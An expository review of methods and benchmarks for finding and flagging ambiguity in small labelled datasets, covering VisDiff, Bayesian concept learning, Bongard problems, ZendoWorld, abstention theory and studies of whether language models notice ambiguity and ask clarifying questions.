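The approach grew out of simpler methods. In description-based classification, a language model lists visible features of each category, such as a tiger's stripes, and CLIP scores a picture against each feature. Keyword methods for finding bias in a dataset caption the pictures that a classifier gets wrong and pick out words unusually common in those captions. GS-CLIP, an early system for comparing two sets of images, chose its descriptions from a fixed bank of phrases. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) replaced the bank with sentences that a language model writes for each comparison, an idea taken from work on text datasets.

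One test case for the VisDiff method compares 100 pictures of people practising yoga in the mountains with 100 of people meditating there. VisDiff draws 20 pictures at random from each set. A captioning model, BLIP-2, describes each picture, and GPT-4 proposes differences between the two lists of captions. VisDiff repeats this with new samples and pools the results. *ImageSet2Text* (2025), which builds on VisDiff, reports that VisDiff usually produces a total of 30 proposals over three rounds.

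CLIP then measures how similar each proposed description is to every picture in both sets. The description's score is the probability that a random picture from the first set is more similar to it than a random picture from the second. A score of 1 means the description separates the sets perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance. VisDiff drops descriptions whose similarities don't differ significantly between the sets and ranks the rest by score. For the yoga pictures, all the top five descriptions captured the intended difference.

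Dunlap and colleagues built most of their benchmark by having GPT-4 write 150 pairs of sentences at three levels of difficulty, then using a web search to find 100 pictures for each sentence. GPT-4 also graded the answers, giving half marks for a partial match, and its grades correlated well (0.80) with those of four people. The table gives accuracy for the top description and for the best of the top five. BLIP-2 and GPT-4 propose the descriptions in every row, and only the scoring model changes.

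| Scoring model | Easy, top 1 / top 5 | Medium, top 1 / top 5 | Hard, top 1 / top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, similarity to the picture | 88% / 99% | 75% / 86% | 61% / 80% |
| LLaVA, yes or no from the picture | 78% / 99% | 58% / 80% | 38% / 62% |
| Vicuna, yes or no from a caption | 60% / 92% | 49% / 77% | 31% / 61% |

The top-five figures roughly measure coverage, since they are how often a short list contains the intended concept. A figure of 80% is impressive for hard pairs such as men wearing Rolex watches versus men wearing Omega watches. The method also tolerates wrong labels. When Dunlap and colleagues swapped 30% of the pictures between the hard sets, top-one accuracy fell from 63% to 49%.

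With the tank pictures, both "tank" and "sunny" should score close to 1, so VisDiff could in principle list both. But a small labelled set makes the scores much less reliable. *RadDiff* (2026), which applies the same scheme to radiology images, uses the scoring step to check proposals from 40 sampled images against the full sets. With only 20 labelled pictures, the proposing model has already used all of them, so none are left for an independent check. At the usual 5% significance level, one or two of 30 unrelated descriptions would pass by chance. The real number could be higher, because the model wrote the descriptions to fit the same pictures.

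### Sentences as hypotheses

VisDiff ranks descriptions by how well they separate the examples, without accounting for how plausible each one was beforehand. Ellis (2023), in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, includes prior plausibility by applying Bayes' rule to hypotheses written as sentences, whereas Tenenbaum had used a fixed list of hypotheses.

Ellis tested this on the number game, using the ratings that Tenenbaum had collected. The possible concepts for the number 16 now include anything that words can express, even "97 and 16". A language model, Codex, receives the example numbers and completes a description of the concept, and the program repeats this up to 100 times and removes duplicates. Codex then translates each description into a short Python program, which runs on every number from 1 to 100 to find the concept's members. The likelihood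 of an example *X* under a description *C* is

*p*(*X* | *C*) = (1 − ε)/|*C*| + ε/100 if *X* is a member, and ε/100 if it isn't.

This is the size principle with a small allowance ε for mistakes, so one stray example makes a concept less probable without ruling it out. The prior *p*(*C*) comes from a language model that gives natural phrasings a higher probability than odd ones. In a second version, Ellis tuned the prior to match people's ratings.

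The untuned version matched people's ratings reasonably well and the tuned version matched them very closely, using 50 to 100 sentences where Tenenbaum's model used 5,083 hypotheses. The tuned prior has hundreds of adjustable weights and learned from other ratings by the same eight people, which makes its close match less surprising. A more informative result is that the match was poor when the language model wrote its sentences without being given the examples. The space of number concepts is too large for random guesses to find the relevant ones.

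A larger experiment used 112 logical concepts about coloured shapes and data from 1,596 people. With 100 new proposals after each batch of examples, the tuned model accounted for 81% of the variation in people's answers. Ellis compared it with a program that searched a formal language of 28 basic terms, which an expert had chosen for these concepts. He then invented two concepts that the expert hadn't anticipated, "shapes with the majority color" and "shapes with the least common color". People learned them within two or three batches, and the sentence-based model within two to four. The formal program could not learn them, because no combination of its 28 terms expresses either one. This is the best argument for writing candidate concepts as sentences, since nobody has to foresee which concepts people will want.

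However, a concept gets no weight unless the language model proposes it. Suppose each sentence has a 2% chance of being the intended concept, independently of the others. A hundred sentences will miss it about 13% of the time, and a dozen will miss it about 78% of the time. If the model would never write the sentence, more sampling won't help. As with any other incomplete inventory, nothing in the calculation shows that the right concept is missing.

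Ellis also restricts the method to symbolic concepts such as "prime numbers less than 30" and leaves out perceptual ones such as "dog". A Python program can check exactly whether a number is prime, but checking whether a sentence applies to a picture requires another model.

### Twelve pictures and a rule

Bongard problems come closest to the task of listing what a small labelled set might mean, because the solver gets a dozen labelled pictures and no list of options. Mikhail Bongard published 100 of them in 1970. Each has six drawings on the left and six on the right, and the solver has to put into words a rule that separates them, such as that the shapes on one side have smooth outlines. A problem can have more than one correct answer.

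Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues (2026), in *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning*, combined sentences with programs. For each problem, a vision-language model writes 12 possible rules. For variety, half the prompts include the solutions to the three preceding problems and half include the solutions to three random ones. A verifier then tests each rule by using it to classify held-back pictures. It first prompts the model to write the rule as a Python program that measures the drawings. If a program classifies at least 90% of the training pictures correctly, the verifier uses it on the held-back ones. Otherwise the vision-language model classifies them by reasoning in words.

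| Solver | Problems solved, out of 99 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one answer | 24 |
| GPT-4o, 12 rules and verifier | 31 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one answer | 44 |
| Average person, from an earlier study | 47 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 12 rules and verifier | 51 |

Writing several rules and checking them solved seven more problems with either model. Langenfeld and colleagues don't report how much of that gain comes from having 12 attempts and how much from the programs. When they supplied the correct rule and tested only the verifier, programs did better than Claude's reasoning in words on spatial problems (79% against 74%) but worse on number problems (76% against 88%). Many of the number problems require dividing each drawing into parts in a different way, which is hard to program.

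In some of the remaining failures, the models never proposed the correct rule. One such rule is that a triangle lies on the concave side of an arc. The models did well on earlier problems about triangles and about concavity but never suggested this combination, so the verifier had no correct rule to select. The models may also have memorized answers, since the puzzles and their solutions have been in print for decades. Langenfeld and colleagues found that swapping the two sides of each problem hardly changed the models' accuracy, but they supplied the correct rule, so the test can't show whether a model worked out a rule or remembered it.

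On newer versions of the puzzles, models are much better at recognising a rule than at stating it. *Bongard-RWR+* (Pawlonka, Małkiński and Mańdziuk, 2025) contains 5,400 problems that express Bongard's abstract rules in realistic generated pictures. The best of four open models chose the right rule from two options 91% of the time and from 16 options 57% of the time, and all four struggled to state it unaided. With 16 options, the best model scored 62% on the third of problems with the most varied pictures and 50% on the third with the least varied. If every picture that illustrates "vertical" shows a tree, "nature" and "green" fit as well. A labelled set of similar pictures therefore leaves more rival concepts and also makes the intended one harder to find.

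The gap persists in current models. *RuleForge* (Xu, Wang and Zheng, 2026) tested GPT-6-Sol on new problems built from 62 basic rules and from combinations of two rules.

| Task for GPT-6-Sol | Basic rules and other rules from the training set | Held-out combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the rule from a list | 68.8% | 84.1% |
| State the rule unaided | 21.3% | 5.3% |

GPT-6-Sol had no special training for the task, so "held-out" matters only for the smaller models in the study. A small language model marked the free answers and disagreed with people on 6% of a sample. The 5.3% score is no larger than that disagreement rate, so its exact value means little, but marking errors of that size can't explain a gap of almost 80 points. The result suggests that these models are much better at checking a candidate than at thinking of one, so a method that has them write the list relies on their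 weaker ability. It also suggests giving a model a fixed list of concepts to choose from, such as the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder.

### Building rules from proposed parts

A program can also get the parts of a rule from the vision-language model, then search for the rule that combines them. Wüst, Stammer and colleagues (2025) did this in *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs*, partly because models often generate rules that contradict the examples. In one case, the positive pictures showed birthday cakes with candles, and a model generated the rule "contains candle or candles", although one of the negative pictures also had candles.

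In their method, the model first proposes objects, properties and actions that seem relevant, such as "cake", "candles", "colorful" and "blow". It then records which of these appear in each picture. A search combines them with "and", "or", "not" and counting into programs, and ranks the programs by how many labelled pictures they classify correctly. To break ties, it uses the probability of each program, which is lower for longer programs and depends on the weight of each part. For a part *e*, the weight is

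*P*(*e*) ∝ (*n*₊ / *N*₊) × (*n*₊ / (*n*₊ + *n*₋)),

where *n*₊ and *n*₋ are the numbers of positive and negative pictures that contain it and *N*₊ is the total number of positive pictures. A part that appears in all six positive pictures and two negative ones gets 1 × 6/8 = 0.75. One that appears in three positive pictures and no negative ones gets 0.5.

Across five datasets, the method raised the average accuracy of five open models on new pictures by 5.5 to 13.5 percentage points. The gains were smaller with GPT-5. On a dataset of everyday scenes with logical rules, GPT-5 scored 78.5% when it reasoned at length. It scored 81.8% when a version without reasoning supplied the parts for the search, and 84.3% when a version with brief reasoning supplied them. These GPT-5 figures come from single runs.

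If the model proposes "tank" and "bright" for the tank pictures, then "tank", "bright", "tank and bright" and "tank or bright" would all classify every labelled picture correctly. The search prefers short programs, so it would rank the two sensible candidates, "tank" and "bright", above the combinations. These two have the same weight, since both appear in every positive picture and no negative one. But the method returns only the top program, so its output would not show the ambiguity. With a small change, it could return every short program that ties for first place.

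Wüst and colleagues found a real case of this in computer-generated scenes of coloured shapes. Programs built from one model's proposals sometimes relied on red and gold, which fitted the examples but weren't part of the rule. The researchers noticed this by reading the programs, and when they removed the two colours from the list of properties, accuracy rose by 13.3 points. As with the gender features that Marks and colleagues removed, people could correct the mistake because the list was readable, but they had to know which concept was wrong.

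### Finding a hidden rule by experiment

In the board game Zendo, one player has a secret rule and the others build arrangements of plastic pieces to find out which ones follow it. *Playing ZendoWorld* (2026) turns the game into a test for AI systems, with 22 hidden rules such as "at least 3 blue pieces" and "an odd number of flat wedges". The player starts with one picture that follows the rule and one that doesn't. On each turn it designs a new scene of up to seven blocks, wedges and pyramids and predicts whether the scene follows the rule. If the prediction is correct, the player may guess the rule. After a wrong guess, the game shows a scene that the guess classifies incorrectly. The player loses if it hasn't found the rule after 30 labelled scenes.

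The study compares four kinds of agent. The plain agent is GPT-5 mini, a vision-language model, playing by itself. The Bayesian agent, which extends a method from Ellis's group, uses the same model to write rules as sentences, weights them by how well they fit, and uses those weights to choose its experiments. The program agent is a version of Wüst and colleagues' method. The "oracle" agent, included as an approximate upper limit, has a vision system trained on these scenes and a formal language designed for the rules.

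Nineteen people also played, but only with six of the rules, so their overall win rate is not directly comparable with the agents'. The third column gives a closer comparison, using results from those six rules.

| Player | Wins, all 22 rules | Wins, the six rules people played | Correct predictions about scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | not tested | 73.3% | 53.9% |
| Oracle agent | 95.5% | 83.3% | 68.2% |
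| Plain agent | 44.5% | 40.0% | 56.7% |
| Program agent | 18.2% | 0% | 66.6% |
| Bayesian agent | 13.6% | 13.3% | 75.2% |

The comparison is still loose, because all the participants came from the researchers' own institution and only five of them played all six games.

The oracle agent lost only on the rule "same number of blue pieces and red pieces". The researchers had deliberately left the term for "same number" out of its language, so it could not express the rule, and it failed in all five attempts. People found this rule in seven games out of ten. The plain and Bayesian agents could have expressed it in English but also failed every time, so being able to express a concept doesn't guarantee that a model will propose it.

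The Bayesian agent predicted labels best and won least often. A weighted vote among many roughly correct sentences can predict most labels even if none of them states the rule. The players also chose the scenes whose labels they predicted, so an agent could score well by building scenes with obvious labels. For both reasons, label accuracy is poor evidence that an agent has found the intended concept.

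To measure how useful the experiments were, the researchers took up to 20 of the most probable rules that fitted the examples so far. If these rules give a proposed scene a total probability *p* of following the hidden rule, its expected information is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

A scene that divides the rules evenly gives 1 bit of information, one that divides them 95 to 5 gives about 0.29 bits, and one on which they all agree gives none. If "tank" and "bright" are the only candidates and equally probable, a picture of a dark tank gives 1 bit and another bright tank gives 0. After about ten examples, the plain and Bayesian agents were proposing scenes that gave almost no information, and random scenes were more informative. The Bayesian agent picked the best of ten possible scenes each time, but it judged them using its own list of rules, so a poor list led to poor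 choices.

Difficulty seeing the scenes explains only part of this. When the researchers replaced the pictures with exact written descriptions, the plain agent's win rate rose to 57.6%, the program agent's to 48.5% and the Bayesian agent's to 24.2%. Models larger than GPT-5 mini were not clearly better. As the plain agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro won 45.5% of games and Claude Opus 4.8 won 18.2%. Both won 36.4% as the program agent, twice GPT-5 mini's rate.

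In one respect the game is easier than interpreting a user's labels, because players can check every guess and get a counterexample if it is wrong. But both people and agents sometimes came close to the right rule, saw a counterexample, and then changed their guess so much that they ended up further away.

### Whether the sentence and its scorer mean the same thing

A user who reads "contains a tank" will assume that the phrase has its ordinary meaning, but the program has tested only the behaviour of a scoring model. Suppose the labelled pictures are all bright tanks and dark forests, and CLIP's similarity to "a photo of a tank" is 0.30 for bright tanks, 0.23 for dark tanks, 0.21 for bright forests and 0.18 for dark forests. The program needs a threshold to turn these similarities into answers, and any value between 0.18 and 0.30 separates the labelled pictures perfectly. The midpoint, 0.24,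 would classify every dark tank as "not a tank", even though the user had approved the right description.

VisDiff's accuracy also depended heavily on the scoring model. With the same method of proposing descriptions, the top-ranked description was correct for 31% of the hard pairs with the worst scorer and 61% with the best.

Translating a sentence into a program makes its meaning exact, but someone or something still has to choose that meaning. In the number game, "powers of two" has seven members up to 100 if the Python program counts 1 and six if it starts at 2. For a Bongard problem about elongated and compact shapes, Langenfeld and colleagues' system writes a program with an adjustable boundary between the two and searches for the value that best fits the labelled drawings. The labels therefore help to define "elongated", and a different set of drawings could change its meaning. Vision-language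 programs have a similar weakness because their exact logic relies on a model to classify each picture as containing something "small" or not. Wüst and colleagues found that one model often left out size even though it had listed size as a relevant property.

Langenfeld and colleagues point out that a program's answers necessarily follow from its code, whereas a model that produces a rule in words may classify pictures on some other basis. A user can partly guard against this by checking how the scorer classifies a few unlabelled pictures, especially ones where two candidates differ, before accepting a description.

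### One rule or several

A long list of sentences may express only one concept. The top five descriptions for the yoga pictures all expressed the same difference. VisDiff's benchmark counts that as success, but a user would have nothing to choose between. Ellis's program removes duplicate sentences but would keep both "powers of two" and "numbers of the form 2ⁿ". A program can merge such descriptions by checking that they cover the same numbers. For pictures, it could merge descriptions that give the same answers on a large unlabelled collection, which is how Lee and colleagues define equivalent rules.

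Models may also settle on one idea too early. The plain agent's scenes in ZendoWorld were uninformative, as one would expect from a player who has only one rule in mind and no alternatives to test it against. But the Bayesian agent kept many rules at once and its scenes were no better, so having more hypotheses isn't enough if they are all wrong in similar ways.

There is little direct evidence about whether models would list true rivals, because these benchmarks score an answer against one intended rule. To remove some ambiguous problems, Xu and colleagues' generator rejects a set of pictures if a simple property other than the rule, such as the number of objects, also separates the two sides perfectly. This makes scoring fair but excludes the ambiguous sets that matter here. A better test would give a model 20 pictures from Waterbirds-CC, where bird and background always match, and count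 how often its list includes both.

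## From a list of candidates to a judgement of ambiguity

After listing candidates, a program still has to decide whether to interrupt the user. A reasonable rule is to report ambiguity when at least two sufficiently plausible candidates fit the labels and disagree on inputs that will matter. If candidates didn't have to fit, the program would ask about concepts that the labels have already ruled out. If they didn't have to be plausible, candidates like "tank if photographed before today" would make the program report ambiguity for every labelled set. If the disagreement didn't have to matter, the program would ask whether "tank" includes toy tanks even if the user's archive contains no toys.

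The labels only determine which candidates fit, so plausibility has to come from a prior, such as the probability a language model gives to a description, or from a person's judgement. The user supplies the relevant inputs, usually unlabelled pictures from the setting where the classifier will be used. If these include no dark tanks and no bright forests, "tank" and "bright" agree on every picture and the rule detects no ambiguity between them. Rare inputs are also a problem, because five dark tanks among 10,000 pictures add little to the total disagreement but may be the ones the user cares about most.

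*Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule to build a benchmark for data-science agents, which are language models that write and run code to analyse data. It keeps an ambiguous task only if the task has at least two reasonable interpretations and the choice between them would change something a competent analyst does.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, formalise this for a program that learns to imitate a person. The program ranks its models of the person by probability and keeps each model whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that model and all those ranked above it. It takes each possible action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it, and asks the person with the remaining probability. When the models are yes-or-no rules, the program acts alone if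 they agree and always asks if they disagree. In a toy example with about half a million possible models of a travel agent, it asked about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client left in any of 20 runs. However, most steps required no decision, and the correct model was among the candidates by design.

### Why silence needs more support than an alarm

An alarm can be correct even if the inventory lacks the intended concept. If the user meant "military vehicle" and the program lists only "tank" and "bright", the labels are still ambiguous and the warning is useful. But the program may resolve the ambiguity badly. If the user labels a dark tank "yes", the program will settle on "tank" and later reject armoured cars.

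If the inventory contains only "bright", the program has one candidate, so it doesn't flag any ambiguity and uses the wrong rule. Not flagging ambiguity is justified only if the inventory covers the intended concept and the program hasn't wrongly rejected that concept, for example because a feature missed one picture. If the intended concept is the only candidate left, not flagging ambiguity does no harm, though the labels could still be ambiguous because they also fit a concept missing from the inventory.

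Learning theory has the same limitation. *Knows What It Knows*, by Li, Littman and Walsh, introduced KWIK, a framework in which a program may answer "I don't know" but must be right whenever it predicts. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) points out that this requirement makes no sense if the true rule is outside the class of rules the program considers. Recent work such as *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) still assumes that the true rule is in that class.

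Suppose candidate A has a probability of 0.6 and candidate B has 0.3, leaving 0.1 for all the concepts outside the inventory. For a given input, let *q* be the unknown share of that 0.1 belonging to concepts that classify the input as "yes".

| Classification by A and B | Probability of "yes" | Range | If the program ignores the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A yes, B no | 0.6 + 0.1*q* | 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.67 |
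| A no, B yes | 0.3 + 0.1*q* | 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.33 |
| Both yes | 0.9 + 0.1*q* | 0.9 to 1 | 1 |
| Both no | 0.1*q* | 0 to 0.1 | 0 |

A program that ignores the remainder rescales 0.6 and 0.3 so that they add up to 1. Where A and B disagree, its figure is within the correct range, so the error does little harm. The error is most serious where both classify the input as "yes", because the program then reports certainty and does not flag the input as ambiguous, although the evidence supports only 0.9.

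### Whether anyone can estimate the remainder

The 0.1 was an assumption, and it is hard to replace with a measurement. Cohen and colleagues face the same problem. They recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below the true model's prior weight, but concede that this weight "will have to be estimated".

One way to estimate the chance that an inventory misses the intended concept is to use results from earlier tasks. If inventories contained the concept in 90 of 100 tasks where researchers knew the answer, 0.1 is a sensible starting figure for a similar task. A small number of tasks supports only weak claims, since 30 tasks without a miss are still compatible with a miss rate of almost 10%. Past results may also be a poor guide for a less typical user, such as a specialist with an unusual concept in mind.

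The program could also run spot checks, asking the user to label a few random inputs on which A and B agree. Ordinary active learning tends to avoid these inputs because the program is confident about them. If both candidates classify a picture as "yes" and the user labels it "no", both are wrong, unless the user made a slip. If the user labels it "yes", the remainder shrinks, because the label rules out outside concepts that would have given "no". If each such label rules out half of the outside weight, the remainder falls from 10% to about 5% after one label and to about 0.3% after five. Spot checks can therefore expose a badly inadequate inventory, but they won't reliably find subtle omissions. An outside concept that differs from A and B on only one picture in 100 would survive five checks 95% of the time.

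### Keeping false alarms down

Some alternative always fits the labels, so a detector that reported every alternative would be useless. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* gives an extreme case where exactly one of 2ⁿ inputs is positive. A program that must be certain before it predicts may need to see 2ⁿ − 1 inputs first (1,023 when *n* is 10), while a program that always guesses "no" makes only one mistake.

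How often a program must abstain depends partly on the inventory's star number, described in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023). This is the size of the largest group of inputs that meets a condition relative to a single base concept. For each input in the group, the inventory must contain another concept that differs from the base concept on that input and on no other in the group. If the star number is a finite *s*, a program that never errs can handle *T* random inputs with at most about *s* log *T* abstentions. If it is infinite, in some cases the share of inputs the program abstains on never shrinks towards zero.

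Linear heads have an infinite star number because, for any number of points on a circle, one line can leave them all on the same side and, for each point, another line can cut off only that point. An inventory of just "tank" and "bright" has a star number of 1. A shorter inventory therefore requires fewer questions but is more likely to omit the intended concept.

Merging near-duplicates, candidates that give the same answers on nearly all of the relevant inputs, shortens the list with less risk. The program should add their weights before it applies a threshold for plausibility. If ten paraphrases of "contains a tank" have a weight of 0.06 each, none would pass a threshold of 0.1, but together they have 0.6. However, merging every neighbouring pair can join candidates that differ a lot. "Brighter than 4.0" and "brighter than 4.1" may differ on only 1% of pictures, and so may 4.1 and 4.2,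 but a program that keeps merging such pairs ends up treating 4.0 and 6.0 as the same concept. It is safer to pick the most plausible candidate, merge only those close to it, and then repeat with the rest.

After merging, the program can rank the candidates by plausibility and consider the burden of asking a question. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes KWIK as the special case in which a mistake carries an infinite penalty and an abstention a finite one. With those penalties, any probability left for meanings not on the list, however small, would oblige the program to ask about every input, including those on which all its candidates agree.

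For most users, a mistake does limited harm. Suppose the classifier will sort 1,000 pictures, and A and B disagree on 5% of them. If the program chooses A and B is right, it makes 50 mistakes. B has a 0.3 probability of being right, so the expected number of mistakes is 15, and a question is worth asking if the user would rather answer it than put up with 15 mistakes. If A and B disagree on only one picture in 1,000, the expected number is 0.3, and the question is probably not worth asking.

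People let many ambiguities pass without asking about them. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) examined conversations in which one person follows another's building instructions, and found that clarifying questions rarely targeted ambiguous wording directly.

### AmbiBench and AmbiEnt

An experiment on detecting ambiguity has to record whether a system notices it. AmbiBench, the first well-known benchmark for ambiguous tasks, instead measured whether a system gets the right answer once someone has resolved the ambiguity. For this benchmark, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022), in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, wrote sentences with two features each, either of which could determine the label, X or Y. For example, "The duck is in the canyon" has an animal as its subject and an outdoor location.

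With one example of each class and no informative instruction, people and many models scored about 50%. A model that detected the ambiguity and answered at random would get the same score as one that relied on the wrong feature. The exception was negation, where people scored 100% without being told the feature, so they evidently found it much more plausible than the alternative.

In a second test, the number of examples grew to 20. The best model, text-davinci-002, did better than the human participants, but every model did worse than an ideal learner that knew both possible features. Tamkin and colleagues also fine-tuned an older model on 272 ambiguous sets of examples from four of the tasks. It then matched text-davinci-002 on the other two tasks, while training on unambiguous versions gave no improvement. Training on ambiguous examples evidently teaches a model to use later evidence.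 However, the benchmark didn't let the model report that the evidence was insufficient, and it covered only two possible tasks at a time.

*We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to testing detection, though in sentences rather than labelled sets. Its dataset, AmbiEnt, contains 1,645 pairs of sentences. Linguists marked whether the first sentence in each pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither, and gave several answers when a sentence had several readings. About 35% of the pairs were ambiguous. When GPT-4 wrote out the different readings, human judges accepted its answers 32% of the time, compared with about 90% for the linguists' own.

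GPT-4 also contradicted itself. For 76% of pairs of readings, it accepted that the sentence could have either meaning, but also accepted that each was the only possible meaning. People accepted 97% of the real readings, but also 47% of the distractors, which were imperfect paraphrases made by translating the sentence into Yorùbá and back.

Liu and colleagues then built a detector for ambiguous political claims. It compared each of 200 claims with five paraphrases, and flagged the claim if a classifier gave more than one answer for any of them. It caught 88.8% of the claims that fact-checkers had described as ambiguous, but only 12.4% of its flags were for such claims. Using five paraphrases raises the number of false alarms. If each paraphrase independently had a 20% chance of causing a clear claim to be flagged, the claim would have a 67% chance of being flagged. But many of the apparent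 false alarms were real ambiguities that the fact-checkers hadn't mentioned, so the measured precision depended partly on what the fact-checkers chose to write about.

### Whether newer models notice and ask

A comment on Arbital's entry about ambiguous inductions argued that a moderately sophisticated reasoner could work out what a person would say about two rival classifications, so the difficulty would be its motivation, not its ability. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found something similar with 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. When they prompted models to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models identified 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When they asked the models the questions directly, almost every response gave an answer, and even the models that asked clarifying questions most often did so in only about 5% of responses to ambiguous questions.

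The ability was also limited, because most models classified many clear questions as ambiguous. GPT-4 had the opposite bias, classifying roughly 90% of the clear questions correctly but at most 27% of the ambiguous ones. Compared with people, the models gave too little weight to scope, as in "Where did fighting happen in WWI?", which could call for a continent or a single battle. The choice between "tank" and "military vehicle" is similar. The ten models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were already old when the study appeared.

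Stoisser and colleagues tested newer models on tasks much closer to a confounded labelled set. In each of 51 prediction tasks, they renamed the target column "val_1" or "val_2" and gave the other name to a decoy column. The decoy had the same distribution of values, and on 40 of the tasks it was about as predictable from the other data as the target was (the two scores were within 0.05 of each other). The prompt asked the agent to predict "value". In a second condition, the agent could first ask one question, which another model answered truthfully.

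| Model | Right column, no invitation to ask | Wrong column, no invitation to ask | Right column, one question available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43% | 43% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 47% | 47% | 78% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 59% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 39% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27% | 63% | 71% |

The remaining runs failed or ran out of time. When the agents were not invited to ask questions, at most 4% of cases had a final answer that flagged the choice of column clearly enough for a user to correct it, though some agents acknowledged the ambiguity in their working notes.

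The study also measured false alarms by letting agents ask questions on the original, clear tasks. With a prompt that discouraged unnecessary questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked on 94% of the ambiguous tasks and none of the clear ones. On a separate set of tasks, where Stoisser and colleagues had removed the description of how they would score the results, the same kind of prompt reduced GPT-5.4's rate of asking to zero and Claude Haiku 4.5's to 5%. A more permissive prompt led to many needless questions, often about style. No model did well on both sets of tasks with either prompt.

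This may be because the agents could see the two columns in the data but had to think of the possible scoring methods themselves. That would fit the gap between recognising a rule and proposing one in the picture puzzles. But the two sets of tasks came from different benchmarks, and Stoisser and colleagues caution against comparing them directly.

Signs of ambiguity may also be visible inside a model. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) used examples such as "Hwasong-6: North Korea", which could pair a product with its producer or with its country. These examples weakened the model's internal signals for the intended task, naming the producer, and activated the signals for naming the country. A program could treat two active tasks as a warning of ambiguity, although the researchers already knew which other task to look for.

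### The missing test

None of these studies measures how often a method would list an unknown second meaning of a small labelled set, but some recent benchmarks measure how completely models list hypotheses. In *HypoSpace*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) used puzzles whose correct answers they could all enumerate, such as all the stacks of blocks that match a view from above. GPT-5 found 98.8% of the stacks when 27 were possible. It found only 75.2% when 125 were possible, although every stack it proposed was correct. Across the two larger puzzles, the three strongest models found between 58% and 79% of the answers.

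Lists like these are more than adequate for flagging a labelled set as ambiguous, which takes only two candidates, but they are much weaker support for leaving a set unflagged. If the intended answer were chosen at random from the possible ones, a list containing 58% of them would omit it 42% of the time.

More sampling may not help much if a model strongly favours a few hypotheses. If five of 100 hypotheses together have 99% of the probability, 200 samples will produce on average at most 5 + 200 × 0.01 = 7 different hypotheses. In one of the harder puzzles, tripling the number of samples didn't reliably improve coverage.

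*Searching for What Matters* (2026) comes closer to the missing test, because its benchmark plants 351 known mechanisms in artificial data tables. But each table has at least a million rows, so the benchmark tests discovery from abundant evidence.

A direct test would start with two known concepts, such as bird and background, and build many labelled sets of 20 examples in which both concepts match every label. The method would merge duplicate candidates and return a ranked list, and the researchers would record how often both concepts appear among the first *k*. A small *k*, such as three or five, would be appropriate because users would probably read only a few candidates. For text, *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) already includes suitable examples, such as verbs whose past and present tenses are the same, which fit "change to the past tense" and "copy the word" equally well.

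The test would also need labelled sets in which the second concept fails to match several labels, to measure false alarms. People would have to check any other candidates that set off an alarm, since some might be real ambiguities the researchers hadn't planned. With a sparse autoencoder, researchers could also delete the features for the intended concept and count how often the program then raises no alarm. A hundred labelled sets would give a rough estimate. If both concepts appeared in 60 of the lists, the true rate would probably be between 50% and 69%.

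Such a test could provide the track record needed to estimate the remainder, but that record would probably be optimistic. Researchers can only plant concepts they have thought of and can find examples for, and a pretrained model is more likely to represent those well than the unusual concept a specialist might have in mind.

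## Concepts that pretrained models represent poorly

Even a good pretrained model may not supply the concept a user has in mind. These failures fall into four kinds, which have different remedies.

| Blind spot | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The embedding doesn't separate the cases | Dogs facing left and dogs facing right have the same embedding | Another encoder, or further training |
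| The embedding separates them, but not linearly | "The word on the picture matches the facial expression" | A non-linear classifier, or a rule that combines heads |
| A head can separate them, but no SAE feature or description does | A bird's marking that isn't in the vocabulary | More features, or a concept that the user supplies |
| The inventory includes the concept but ranks it too low | The lighting, in pictures where a tank fills the frame | A different ranking |

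To prove the second row, suppose one coordinate is +1 for a smile and −1 for a frown, and another is +1 for the word "HAPPY" and −1 for "SAD". A linear head scores each picture by a weighted sum of these coordinates plus a bias *b*. The matching pictures are at (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), so the weights cancel and their scores add up to 2*b*. The scores of the mismatched pictures, at (+1, −1) and (−1, +1), add up to 2*b* for the same reason. A head for "the word matches the face" would need a positive total for the first pair and a total of zero or less for the second, which is impossible because the totals are equal. No linear head can therefore compute this concept, even though the two coordinates determine it. The design of a sparse autoencoder can create similar gaps.

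### Inputs with the same embedding

The most serious blind spot is a collision, in which two inputs that people can tell apart have the same embedding. If φ(*x*₁) = φ(*x*₂), then for every *w* and *b*

*w* · φ(*x*₁) + *b* = *w* · φ(*x*₂) + *b*.

Every head therefore produces the same output for both inputs. If the intended concept includes *x*₁ but not *x*₂, every head misclassifies one of them. More labels don't help, because they affect only the choice of *w* and *b*. The same is true of non-linear classifiers, sparse autoencoders and anything else whose only input is φ(*x*), since a function can't return two values for one input.

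Two real photographs are unlikely to have exactly the same embedding, but nearly identical embeddings also cause trouble. Suppose a head must give *x*₁ a score of at least 1 and *x*₂ a score of at most −1. The scores then differ by at least 2, so the length of *w* must be at least 2 divided by the distance between the embeddings. If the embeddings have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.95, they are 0.32 apart and *w* needs a length of at least 6.3. At a similarity of 0.999, the minimum length is about 45. Training that penalises long weight vectors will favour any rival concept that separates the labelled pictures more widely.

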